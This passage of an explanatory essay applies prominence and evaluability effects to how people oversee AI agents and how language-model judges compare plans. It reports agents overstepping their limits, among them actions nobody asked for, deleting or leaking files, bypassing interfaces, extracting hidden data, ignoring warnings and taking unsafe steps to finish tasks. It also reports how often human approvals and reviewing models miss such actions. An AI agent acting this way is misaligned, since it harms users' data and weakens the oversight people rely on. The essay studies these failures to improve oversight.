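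The participants may just have been using nationality to break a tie. Erlandsson therefore ran another version in which the American project would treat only four patients. When people rated the projects side by side, 43 of 66 rated the Polish project higher and 14 rated the American one higher. Those who had to choose split almost evenly: 34 chose the Polish patients and 30 chose the Americans.

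Ties alone would not explain this shift, because only nine people gave the projects equal ratings. But the groups were small, so some of the difference could be chance. Nationality seems to carry more weight in people's choices than in their ratings, but it didn't overwhelm the two extra lives. The effect is much milder than the collapse of humanitarian values that Slovic describes.

### When a safety benefit does worse alone

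Evaluability matters when people consider a public benefit by itself. Irwin and colleagues (1993) compared an improvement in air quality with an improvement in a consumer product. People favoured cleaner air when they chose between the two, but they would pay more for the better product when they valued each alone. Kahneman and Ritov (1994) found a similar reversal with skin cancer among farm workers and a threat to endangered animals. People gave more support to the farm workers when they compared the two problems, but more to the animals when they considered each problem alone.

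Hsee and colleagues argue that the evaluability hypothesis can explain all the reversals between joint and separate evaluation that they review. For air quality, the explanation would be that most people have a fair idea of what a better version of a product is worth but don't know whether a given reduction in pollution is large or small. Comparing the two improvements reminds them that clean air affects everyone's health, though it doesn't teach them anything about pollution.

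Other explanations fit this result at least as well. People named a price in one task and made a choice in the other, so the form of the answer changed along with the number of options they saw. Consumer products already have prices, so people may have found it easier to think of a sum of money for them, as scale compatibility predicts. In the choice, people may have favoured clean air because it was more important and easier to defend, which would be a prominence effect. Some people may also value clean air highly but think polluters or the government should pay for it.

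The farm worker case is harder to explain by evaluability in its simple form. Whether a problem affects humans or animals is a yes-or-no fact, so it should be easy to evaluate, and people know that farm workers are human without reading about endangered animals.

Kahneman and Ritov's result makes more sense if people judge each problem against others of the same kind. Skin cancer among farm workers may seem fairly minor beside other threats to public health, while the near-extinction of a species is about as serious as an animal problem can be. When people see both problems, they compare humans with animals, which may not have occurred to them before. This is still a kind of low evaluability, but people are missing a comparison that would change their minds, not the range of a number.

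The explanation that Bazerman and his colleagues gave for disputes between neighbours might also apply here, if people want to help the animals but feel they should put humans first.

Experiments that vary the number of people saved provide clearer evidence, because nobody disputes that saving more people is better. Erlandsson had participants consider one project that would treat 4 of 4 patients and another that would treat 6 of 100. Both projects raised a treated patient's chance of survival by the same amount. The ratings in the table run from 0 to 100.

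| Task | 4 out of 4 patients | 6 out of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, one project seen | 73 | 44 |
| Rating, both seen | 80 | 63 |
| Choice | 33 people | 38 people |

As with the airport safety equipment, the share of people saved is easier to judge than the number. When people saw both projects side by side, the gap in ratings fell from 29 points to 16, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts, but they still gave higher ratings to the project that helped fewer patients.

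When the same people divided money between the two projects, however, they showed no clear preference, giving an average of 54% to the smaller one and 46% to the larger. Among those who had to choose, a slight majority picked the larger project, whereas in the side-by-side ratings 43 people had rated the smaller one higher and only 27 the larger. The shift from ratings to choice looks like a prominence effect if the number of patients treated is the primary attribute, but dividing money produced some of the same shift without forcing anyone to choose. Erlandsson found a similar pattern in a second study, with 4 out of 5 patients in the smaller project. People divided the money almost equally, and 36 of the 58 who had to choose picked the project that treated more patients. Comparing the projects and having to choose between them each seem to have made the number of patients treated count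 for more.

Proportions can make people overlook differences much bigger than two patients. Slovic describes an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in which people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 lives when it threatened 290,000. These answers imply a value of about $1,111 per life in the first case and $100 in the second.

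Comparing options side by side doesn't always stop people from choosing the one that saves fewer lives. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* cites research in which people preferred saving 225 out of 300 people to saving 230 out of 920. A difference of five lives may have seemed too small to matter beside the difference between 75% and 25%.

### Four predictions

The table gives the prediction for each combination of importance and evaluability. The evidence so far covers some combinations much better than others. Safety is easy to evaluate when, for example, a treatment kills nobody.

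| | Safety is easy to evaluate | Safety is hard to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is the primary attribute | It counts even when people see one option, and it counts for more in choice than in matching. There is direct evidence for the choice part from Persson and colleagues. | It has little influence when people see one option and more when they can compare. In choice it may then count for too much. There is direct evidence from Erlandsson, on the number of patients treated. |
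| Safety is a secondary attribute | People notice it, but it counts for less in choice than in matching. The evidence is indirect and comes from other secondary attributes, such as cost. | It has little influence when people see one option. A comparison helps them judge it, but in choice the primary attribute still takes weight away from it. No experiment discussed so far tests this combination directly. |

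The road safety problem belongs in the top row, but it doesn't fully fit either column. It is hard to judge 500 road deaths a year alone, yet everyone who chose could see that it was lower than 570. National security belongs in the top row if the attribute is the safety of a country's own citizens and in the bottom row if it is the safety of people abroad.

The remedy also depends on whether people rank safety first or second. If they rank it second and then give it even less weight than their own trade-offs imply, they should give it more. If they rank it first, they may already be giving up too much for it, and a clearer safety figure could lead them to give up even more.

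## Are risk and safety the attributes that people ignore in AI plans?

Most people in the experiments so far judged treatments, public programmes or consumer goods. More people now make similar judgments about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending emails. Depending on the agent, a person may approve actions one at a time or pick one of several plans.

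Approving a single action is a case of separate evaluation. When a coding agent asks a programmer for permission to run a command, she doesn't see the other commands that might have done the same job. Suppose the command has a small chance of destroying her files. According to the evaluability hypothesis, the size of that chance should have little influence on her answer, because she has nothing to compare it with. She can judge much more easily whether the command will help with her task.

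Someone choosing among several plans evaluates them jointly, so she can at least see which is safest. But choosing should also make her give more weight to the attribute she considers most important, which favors the safest plan only if she ranks safety first.

### What the two effects could cost

In an invented example, a company wants to move its customer accounts to a new database, and its AI system proposes two plans.

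| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Time | 2 days | 5 days |
| Chance of a $50 million loss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Each day costs the company another $5,000, so the expected totals are

Plan A: $40,000 + (2 × $5,000) + ($50 million ÷ 1,000) = $100,000

Plan B: $60,000 + (5 × $5,000) + ($50 million ÷ 10,000) = $90,000

Plan B is better by $10,000. (For a company that a $50 million loss would bankrupt, it is better by more than that.)

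Plan B costs $35,000 more in money and time, but it reduces the expected loss by $45,000. Suppose the manager who has to choose registers only a share s of that $45,000. Plan A looks better to her whenever

$45,000 × s < $35,000

which means whenever s is below about 78%. She can therefore take the risk fairly seriously and still make the wrong choice. In the survey about serious injuries that Sunstein reviewed, people registered about a tenth of the difference in risk (they offered 20% more instead of 200% more). A manager who did the same here would think Plan A was better by about $30,000.

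She could also understand the risk perfectly and choose Plan A because time is her primary attribute. If she gives time twice the weight it should have, Plan A comes to $110,000 and Plan B to $115,000.

Safety can get too much weight in the same way. If the possible loss is $30 million, the true total costs are $80,000 for Plan A and $88,000 for Plan B, so Plan A is better by $8,000. A manager who doubles the weight of safety calculates totals of $110,000 and $91,000, and so picks Plan B.

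Now suppose the loss is $50 million again, the move is worth $95,000 to the company, and the manager sees only one plan. She should approve Plan B and refuse Plan A. But if 1 in 1,000 seems no worse to her than 1 in 10,000, she will think Plan A costs $55,000 in total and approve it.

We can't tell from her choice of Plan A alone which mistake she made, or whether she made one. If a day of delay really costs her company $9,000, Plan A is the right choice. Most studies of people who oversee AI agents have the same problem, because researchers record what people approved but seldom know what trade-offs those people would have accepted.

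### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users notice risk, because a careful person might approve even more requests. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who refuses only the dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of requests, while someone who refuses 3% at random will approve 97%, including 97% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

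A better test is what people do when a command is dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a study, and they knew only that it was about coding. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, in which an AI model reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

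Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers knew they were in a study, and their test environment contained none of their own files, so some may have read the command and reasonably decided that it could do no harm there.

Anthropic's evidence from real work has different weaknesses. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

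In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted. It said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Seven actions that nobody asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment and analyses data from 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, calendar changes and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its task and 7 went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach.

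One group decided on every action. In another group, an AI model let eight harmless-looking actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They then decided only on actions covered by an "ask" rule. The table shows how often people approved the overreach that reached them.

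| Action | Person decided everything | Model screened first | Person set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
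| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, even if it was harmless. One such action was phoning the airport to check a flight. Few people would mind an assistant doing that, so approving it is hardly a failure of oversight. Excluding that call, people who decided everything approved 32% of the overreach.

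That is a much higher refusal rate than among Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that Yan described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved, while the testers saw a command. Overreach was also common in Yan's experiment, occurring in seven of the 18 actions. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and people who almost never find anything wrong may stop looking.

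In the first column of the table, people approved permanently deleting a file exactly as often as buying $12 insurance or reading private messages. They may have asked only whether an action belonged to the task, and treated nearly everything outside it as about equally bad. This resembles the step-shaped evaluation function of someone who knows the neutral point and little else. But this group had only 34 people, and Yan did not ask how serious they thought each action was. They may have thought the deleted file, an old timesheet, was worthless.

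People who set rules first gave the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreach that came back to them. In total, 60% of the overreach in this group went ahead, compared with 40% among people who decided everything. (Yan added extra participants to this group late in the study, but the result was similar without them.)

Some of these people contradicted themselves. Before the simulated day began, they had said which of several actions the assistant should never take, but they later approved 24 of the 56 requests for those actions that reached them under an "ask" rule. Refusing a particular request means giving up whatever help the action seems to offer, while people give up nothing by saying "never" in advance. This gap between stated principles and decisions is a bit like the one Slovic describes in foreign policy. It isn't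 evidence of a prominence effect, though, because nobody worked out an exact trade-off in either task.

### Tired reviewers

People who have approved dozens of safe requests may stop reading new ones. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be the main part, because testers allowed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The decline may also overstate the effect of fatigue, since testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

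Yan's results also suggest that the number of requests isn't the main problem. People who decided everything answered 18 requests, while those with a screening model answered 10 and those with rules answered about 11 on average. Yet the people who answered all 18 approved the least overreach. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't rule out fatigue over a working day.

Another difference is that fatigue can make people ignore every attribute, while the prominence effect and low evaluability reduce the influence of only one. A tired programmer who clicks "allow" without reading ignores a command's benefits as well as its risks. To distinguish fatigue from the other two effects, an experimenter could swap in a harmless but useless command for some testers and a dangerous one for others. If testers refused the useless command far more often, they must have been reading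 the requests and giving risk too little weight. Anthropic describes only the dangerous kind of swap.

### Risks that the person never saw

Some people approve a dangerous action because nothing in front of them shows the danger. Prominence and evaluability, however, both concern attributes whose values people can see. Hsee's music students could see how many entries the dictionary had, but a programmer who approves a command that secretly copies her passwords has no figure to evaluate.

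*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that would let them do so. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 31 cases, the request shown to the person was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. A person who cared about safety more than anything else could still see no reason to refuse.

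In another 80 cases (a few overlap with those 31), users had told the agent to go ahead without asking. They had made one decision in advance about all risks, so these cases can't show how people respond to a particular risk.

The harm was often serious. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their data, at least some of it was unrecoverable. But they collected only reports of things going wrong, which leaves out the times an agent asked permission to delete a file and then deleted the right one, so the collection can't show how often people approve something harmful.

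A programming experiment came closer to measuring this. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent error, meaning that the code broke a written requirement but passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions and that they could inspect the code, run it or question the agent.

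They fixed the silent error in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

When the check failed, these people readily saw that something was wrong, so we can't conclude that they didn't care about errors. More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers), though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the silent error (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time would have gone to fixing it.

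A passing check, like other yes-or-no facts, is easy to evaluate, while the quality of the code behind it is much harder to judge. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Evaluability could help explain this, but so could the time and effort of reading the code. These developers wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect, which gave them good reason to use a quick test that is usually right.

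### Trusting the agent

A person may also see a risk clearly but believe it is lower than it looks, because the agent has done well so far. Suppose the manager thinks the true chance of disaster under Plan A is 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 1,000. Plan A then comes to $60,000 in total, and she should pick it. She gives safety its full weight and can evaluate the risk easily, but her estimate of it is lower.

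Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and one described this kind of trust. This user checked the system's work at first, but said that "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports a similar trend from Anthropic's study of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

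However, the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. This works well for mistakes that they can see and undo, but it is little help if the agent does irreversible damage early on, such as wiping a hard drive in its first minute.

Experience is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, a user has about an 82% chance of getting through 200 actions without a disaster. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, she has about a 98% chance. Two hundred good results are therefore only slightly more likely with the safer agent, so they are very weak evidence that she has it. They may justify trusting the agent to avoid everyday errors, but they give her little basis for trusting it to avoid the one that would cost $50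 million.

### Signs that people do pay attention to risk

Users of coding agents say they watch for certain dangers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Their answers included the following.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain wider control of the computer more carefully | 77% |
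| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 64% |
| Is less likely to allow an agent to delete files | 69% |
| Would never give an agent access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never give it full control of the computer | 56% |
| Reads permission requests carefully | 48% |
| Skims them | 34% |
| Approves them by default | 21% |

They also cared whether actions could be undone. One interviewee kept backups and used Git, which stores earlier versions of files, so they could recover from mistakes. An agent had once asked this person for permission to delete the whole C drive. Nearly all survey respondents were more willing to let an agent read files than do other things, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage.

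These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are. Nearly half of the practitioners said they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The comparison is rough because the two groups were in different situations. The practitioners also volunteered for a survey about permissions, so they may be more careful than most.

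Their answers are still informative about which risks people notice. Whether a command deletes something, touches sensitive data or requests full control is a yes-or-no fact, which people can evaluate without seeing another command. So people might pay attention to the kind of harm an action could do but be insensitive to how likely that harm is. None of these studies can confirm this, because the requests people saw didn't include a probability.

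People also say they check more carefully when more is at stake. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed would not use an AI system's output directly for high-priority tasks, but accepted it more readily when little depended on the task. This is sensible if people can tell which tasks are important. Several interviewees did not notice they had been careless until something went wrong.

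Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of requests for a single action. If a user sees only one plan, approving it is still separate evaluation, so judging options one at a time doesn't make people approve everything.

Anthropic suggests that users look at plans more closely than at single requests. That is plausible, since a plan covers a whole task and appears much less often. But users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a missing feature or an approach they dislike. Anthropic doesn't break the 39% down by reason or report whether users rejected risky plans more often than safe ones.

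### Has anyone tested the two effects on AI plans?

No study described here directly tests the prominence effect or the evaluability hypothesis on AI plans, and there doesn't seem to be a published study that does. The evidence shows that people often approve harmful actions, but missing information, trust, habit and low stakes can explain much of this. The evidence does not show that people ignore risk more than they ignore other attributes. The claim that they do rests on older experiments with insurance, consumer goods and public programmes.

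The closest study is *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), in which people chose among plans for limiting the damage after an AI agent had done something harmful. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each feature of a plan raised its chance of being picked. Speed and focus had the most influence, and how much the features mattered varied with the kind of situation.

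A quick response to harm is often the safe one, so this result need not mean that people put speed ahead of safety. Someone whose agent has just sent confidential files to the wrong person would want to act fast because of the danger. The study also measured attribute weights only in choice, so it can't show a prominence effect.

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) includes an experiment in which people read about a traveller's preferences and then chose between two travel plans for that traveller. The plans differed in where to stay or what to visit, not in safety. The design would still suit a test of prominence, because people act on someone else's known preferences, as they did in the experiment by Huber and colleagues.

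*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes "evaluability-aware" assistance, but it uses the term for how much effort a person needs to check a complicated proposal. Even a short proposal that is easy to check can contain a figure the reader can't judge as good or bad, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster.

Outside the laboratory, people deciding how closely to supervise an agent face a choice much like the one between Plan A and Plan B. They can approve each action, which is slower and in principle safer, or let the agent run unchecked. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. If speed is the primary attribute for these users, prominence would lead them to choose this mode more often than their own trade-offs between speed and safety justify.

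But they may be making the right trade-offs. People who decided everything in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each action, or about 13 minutes per 100 requests. If a user expects to catch only one dangerous command in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, spending those 13 minutes would reduce her risk much less than it would reduce a careful reviewer's. To say that she undervalues safety, we would need to know how much time she would give up for a given reduction in risk.

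An experimenter could find this out with Plans A and B. One group would choose between them, and another would fill in the cost that made Plan B as good as Plan A. Anyone who followed the company's rates would write $70,000, because $70,000 + $25,000 + $5,000 equals Plan A's $100,000. Any answer above Plan B's actual cost of $60,000 would count as a preference for Plan B. If most of the matching group preferred Plan B by this measure but most of the choosing group picked Plan A, safety would have counted for less in choice than in matching.

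To test evaluability, the experimenter would show other people only one plan and ask for the most they would pay for it. Some of them would also be told how likely a disaster is in comparable projects. If those people offered much less for Plan A, while people who saw both plans hardly changed their minds, it would mean that people originally couldn't tell whether 1 in 1,000 was high or low without a comparison.

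## Do AI models that compare plans show the same effects?

An AI model, such as one of the critics in Drexler's proposal, may reject fifty plans before the hospital manager sees the remaining five. If the model gives too little weight to the chance of failure, it may reject the safest plan, and the manager will never see it, however careful she is.

A model can also obscure a risk when it summarises. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) warns that if a chatbot's summary of a clinical trial leaves out the limits of the findings, doctors who rely on it may prescribe unsafe treatments. A summary of a plan could similarly turn "a 2% chance of losing records" into "low risk".

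Developers usually have a model evaluate options in one of two ways. In pointwise scoring, a form of separate evaluation, the model sees one option and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, a form of joint evaluation, it sees two options and picks the better one. The methods differ in both the number of options shown and the form of the answer, so a difference in their results could come from evaluability, prominence or something else.

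### Ratings with and without a comparison

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, avoided this problem by comparing ratings with ratings. They asked language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. (The answers reflect how a model translates money into words about feelings. They aren't evidence that it has any.)

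Nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt. Two of them, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated amounts one by one with their earlier ratings in view, and rated all the amounts in a single list. Marks and Vollberg then fitted the function

strength of rating = β × (amount)^ρ

Doubling the amount doubles the rating if ρ is 1 and makes no difference if ρ is 0. The last column of the table shows the function applied to £12 and £0.20, which differ by a factor of 60.

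| What the two models saw | ρ | Rating for £12 relative to £0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| One amount | 0.16 to 0.20 | about 2 times as strong |
| One amount and their earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 4 to 10 times |
| All the amounts | 0.87 to 0.98 | 35 to 55 times |

The top row looks much like the step-shaped evaluation function of someone who knows only the neutral point. The models' responses depended on whether the outcome was a win or a loss, but little on its size. The middle row matches the situation of Hsee's house-hunter, who sees one house at a time but remembers the others.

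It is less clear that low evaluability is the cause, because a language model presumably knows what £12 is worth. When it rates a whole list, it may just spread its answers across the scale in proportion to the amounts. Telling a model the range of amounts before it rated one amount on its own, as Hsee did with CD players, would help separate these explanations.

Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses when they saw one amount at a time. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 and equal losses at about −26. A critic with this habit would reward a plan for a benefit more than it would penalize it for an equally large harm. But the imbalance disappeared for GPT-5 nano when it rated all the amounts together, and it reversed for Kimi K2.5.

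The models' choices were also much better than their separate ratings would suggest. When they chose between a gamble and a sure amount, five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time if its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time if it was lower. So a model that hardly distinguishes two outcomes when rating them separately may still tell them apart when choosing between them. However, these outcomes differed only in money, while choosing between plans involves trading one attribute against another.

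### Six models and a water-quality survey

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, did test a trade-off. They gave six models a survey that economists had used to find out what American households would pay for cleaner rivers and lakes. Each model advised a family of four on whether to vote for a policy that would improve water quality but add a yearly tax of between $20 and $3,000 for five years. The model saw one policy at a time. Alexander and Kling asked each question ten times and set the policy's value at the lowest tax for which fewer than half the votes were "yes".

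A sensible adviser should vote "yes" less often as the tax rises. It should also value cleaner water across a region at least as highly as cleaner water in a single watershed within it. The table shows the results, using a household income of $75,000 for the first test.

| Model | "Yes" votes fall as the tax rises | Region worth at least as much as the local watershed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | yes | passed |
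| GPT-5.6 Terra | yes | passed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | only clearly for a distant watershed | failed some comparisons |
| GPT-4o | only clearly for a distant watershed | failed some comparisons |
| GPT-4o mini | hardly | mostly impossible to score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | mostly impossible to score |

Claude Haiku 4.5 voted "yes" all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted "yes" 87% of the time at that tax level. Between them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less than the local watershed in five of eight comparisons, though on a second measure only one of these failures was too large to attribute to chance.

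Alexander and Kling also compared a strict standard of water quality with a looser one. The strict standard delivered everything the looser one did and more, so it should never be worth less. Only Haiku gave it a lower value, and it did so once, with a difference no larger than chance would explain.

A model can pass these tests by getting the direction of an effect right, even if it gets the size wrong. On the second measure, Claude Sonnet 5's value for a one-level improvement was $1,155 a year for the local watershed, $462 for a distant watershed of the same size, and $1,463 for a region about 25 times as large that contained the home. People's average values were $316, $165 and $300. Neither set of values was close to proportional to area, much as people valued saving 2,000 birds almost the same as saving 200,000.

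This may be reasonable, because a family may care mostly about the water near its home. But it means a model could pass the test and still treat a very large harm as only slightly worse than a small one.

The survey also made water quality fairly easy to evaluate by describing six levels, from a natural state to extreme degradation. This gave the models the best and worst possible values. The manager's plans list a 0.5% chance of failure but no best and worst values to compare it with.

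### Comparisons can help the wrong attribute

In Hsee's experiments, people gave more weight to attributes they had good reason to care about when they compared two options. Comparing options can also lead language models to give more weight to attributes that shouldn't count at all.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four older open models, two Llama and two Qwen, judge pairs of chatbot answers. They then rewrote the answer each model had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the model judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the model compared the two answers, but in only 9% when it scored them one at a time.

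In another test, models judged only how well pairs of answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. When the models scored each answer separately, the scores tied for 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. When the same models compared the two answers directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

Evaluability could explain this. A confident tone may be hard to notice in an answer judged alone but obvious next to a flatter one. If so, a model that compares two equally risky plans might choose the one whose backups are described more confidently.

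However, the separate scores may look robust only because they hardly respond to anything. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), separate scores tied for 67% of pairs. When GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs by both methods, comparison recovered information about quality that the separate scores did not show. Comparison may therefore make a model more sensitive to all differences, good and bad, in which case neither method is safer in general.

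Separate scores and pairwise verdicts often disagree. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that separate scores on a five-point scale were inconsistent with pairwise verdicts in 27.5% of cases for GPT-4o and 39.7% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this disagreement is noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of a model's verdicts went against its own majority verdict for the pair. The models were picking winners between answers they scored almost equally, with average scores only 0.19 or 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, depending on the model.

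When Slovic's students had to choose between options they had rated as equal, they usually chose the one that was better on the more important attribute. Models often go by position instead. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports choices between investments shown in both orders. Position decided none of the choices when one investment was better in every respect, 14% when higher returns came with higher risk, and 42% when the two were about equally good by the model's own estimated preferences. Position also seems to matter when models compare records of agents' actions. In one training run described in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a model favoured the first of two such records about 60% of the time.

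Ordinary chatbot answers seldom differ in safety, so they are a poor place to look for its influence. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared 2,205 pairs of answers and called safety a tie in 94.6% of them. Twelve models judged the same pairs, and their agreement with people about safety was scored out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to "A", "B" and "tie". The best model scored 46.1, while always answering "tie" would have scored 39.4.

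### Agents that finish the task and miss the damage

Agents also carry out plans, and their actions can suggest which attributes count. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tested agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim, and checked some of the tasks for harmful side effects. One agent uploaded a software project as instructed but included a file containing a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left but still downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task, which filled the disk.

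Agents often forced their way past obstacles. In 216 attempts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. One agent kept shutting down a word processor and ignoring its warnings about recovering documents. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that agents put visible task completion first.

This resembles prominence, with finishing the task as the primary attribute and side effects as the secondary one. But it can't show a prominence effect, because nobody asked these agents what risk of a leaked key they would accept to finish the upload. The agent that leaked the key may not have noticed it. The one that filled the disk had checked how much space was left, and by its figures the download should just have fitted. It may not have allowed for the space the computer needs for other files.

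*AURA-Eval* (2026) comes closer to testing a trade-off. It stopped agents' tasks at a critical moment and had 20 models produce the next step. Only some versions of a task had a safe way to do what the user wanted. The most advanced models took an unsafe action in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way existed, and in 27% to 40% when avoiding the danger meant giving up the task.

Even this doesn't show that task completion gets too much weight, because someone who uses a weighted sum will also take more risks when they have to give up more to be safe.

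### An experiment on choice and matching in models

No published study seems to compare choice with matching directly in language models. The closest result comes from Alexander and Kling, who also asked the four older models for the highest tax a household should pay. This is a kind of matching, because the right answer is the tax at which the policy is exactly as attractive as going without it.

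In matching, Claude Haiku 4.5's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year, depending on the policy, yet it had voted "yes" to every policy at $3,000. GPT-4o mini's typical answers ranged from $400 to $1,200. Clean water therefore seems to get more weight relative to money in a vote than in matching. We would expect this from the road safety problem if water quality is the primary attribute.

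But the household in the matching task had an income of $100,000, not $75,000. That should have raised the matching answers, so it can't explain why they were lower. The questions also came from different rounds of the study, and a model that votes "yes" at any price may just be inclined to agree. Haiku's matching answers weren't very stable either, since they were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure.

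Other studies estimate how much weight models give to each attribute, but mainly from choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) worked out how much models acting as travel assistants would pay for particular features. *PriceBench* (2026) estimated models' preferences from choices between two or three bookings. Its estimates from the two-option choices correctly predicted 42% to 52% of picks among five options, compared with 20% for guessing. Weights measured on pairs may therefore be only a rough guide to how a model would choose among the manager's five plans.

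Models may also make human-like choices through a different mechanism than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), twelve models chose between cheaper and better products. Like people, they picked the premium product more often when the context suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use. But their sensitivity to price and quality didn't change the way it does in people.

A direct test could ask a model to fill in a missing cost so that two plans are equally attractive. Plan A costs $40,000 and has a 2% chance of serious failure. Plan B has a 0.5% chance, and its cost is blank. An answer of $70,000 would imply a value of $30,000 for the reduction of 1.5 percentage points, or $20,000 a point.

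In new conversations, the same model then chooses between Plan A and versions of Plan B at various prices. Suppose it chooses Plan B whenever the price is below $100,000. Its choices then imply a value of $60,000 for the reduction, or $40,000 a point, so cost has half the relative weight it had in matching. If safety is the primary attribute, θ is 0.5, which is a prominence effect. If the model instead chooses Plan B only below $55,000, safety has less weight in choice than in matching, which would be a prominence effect only if cost were the primary attribute.

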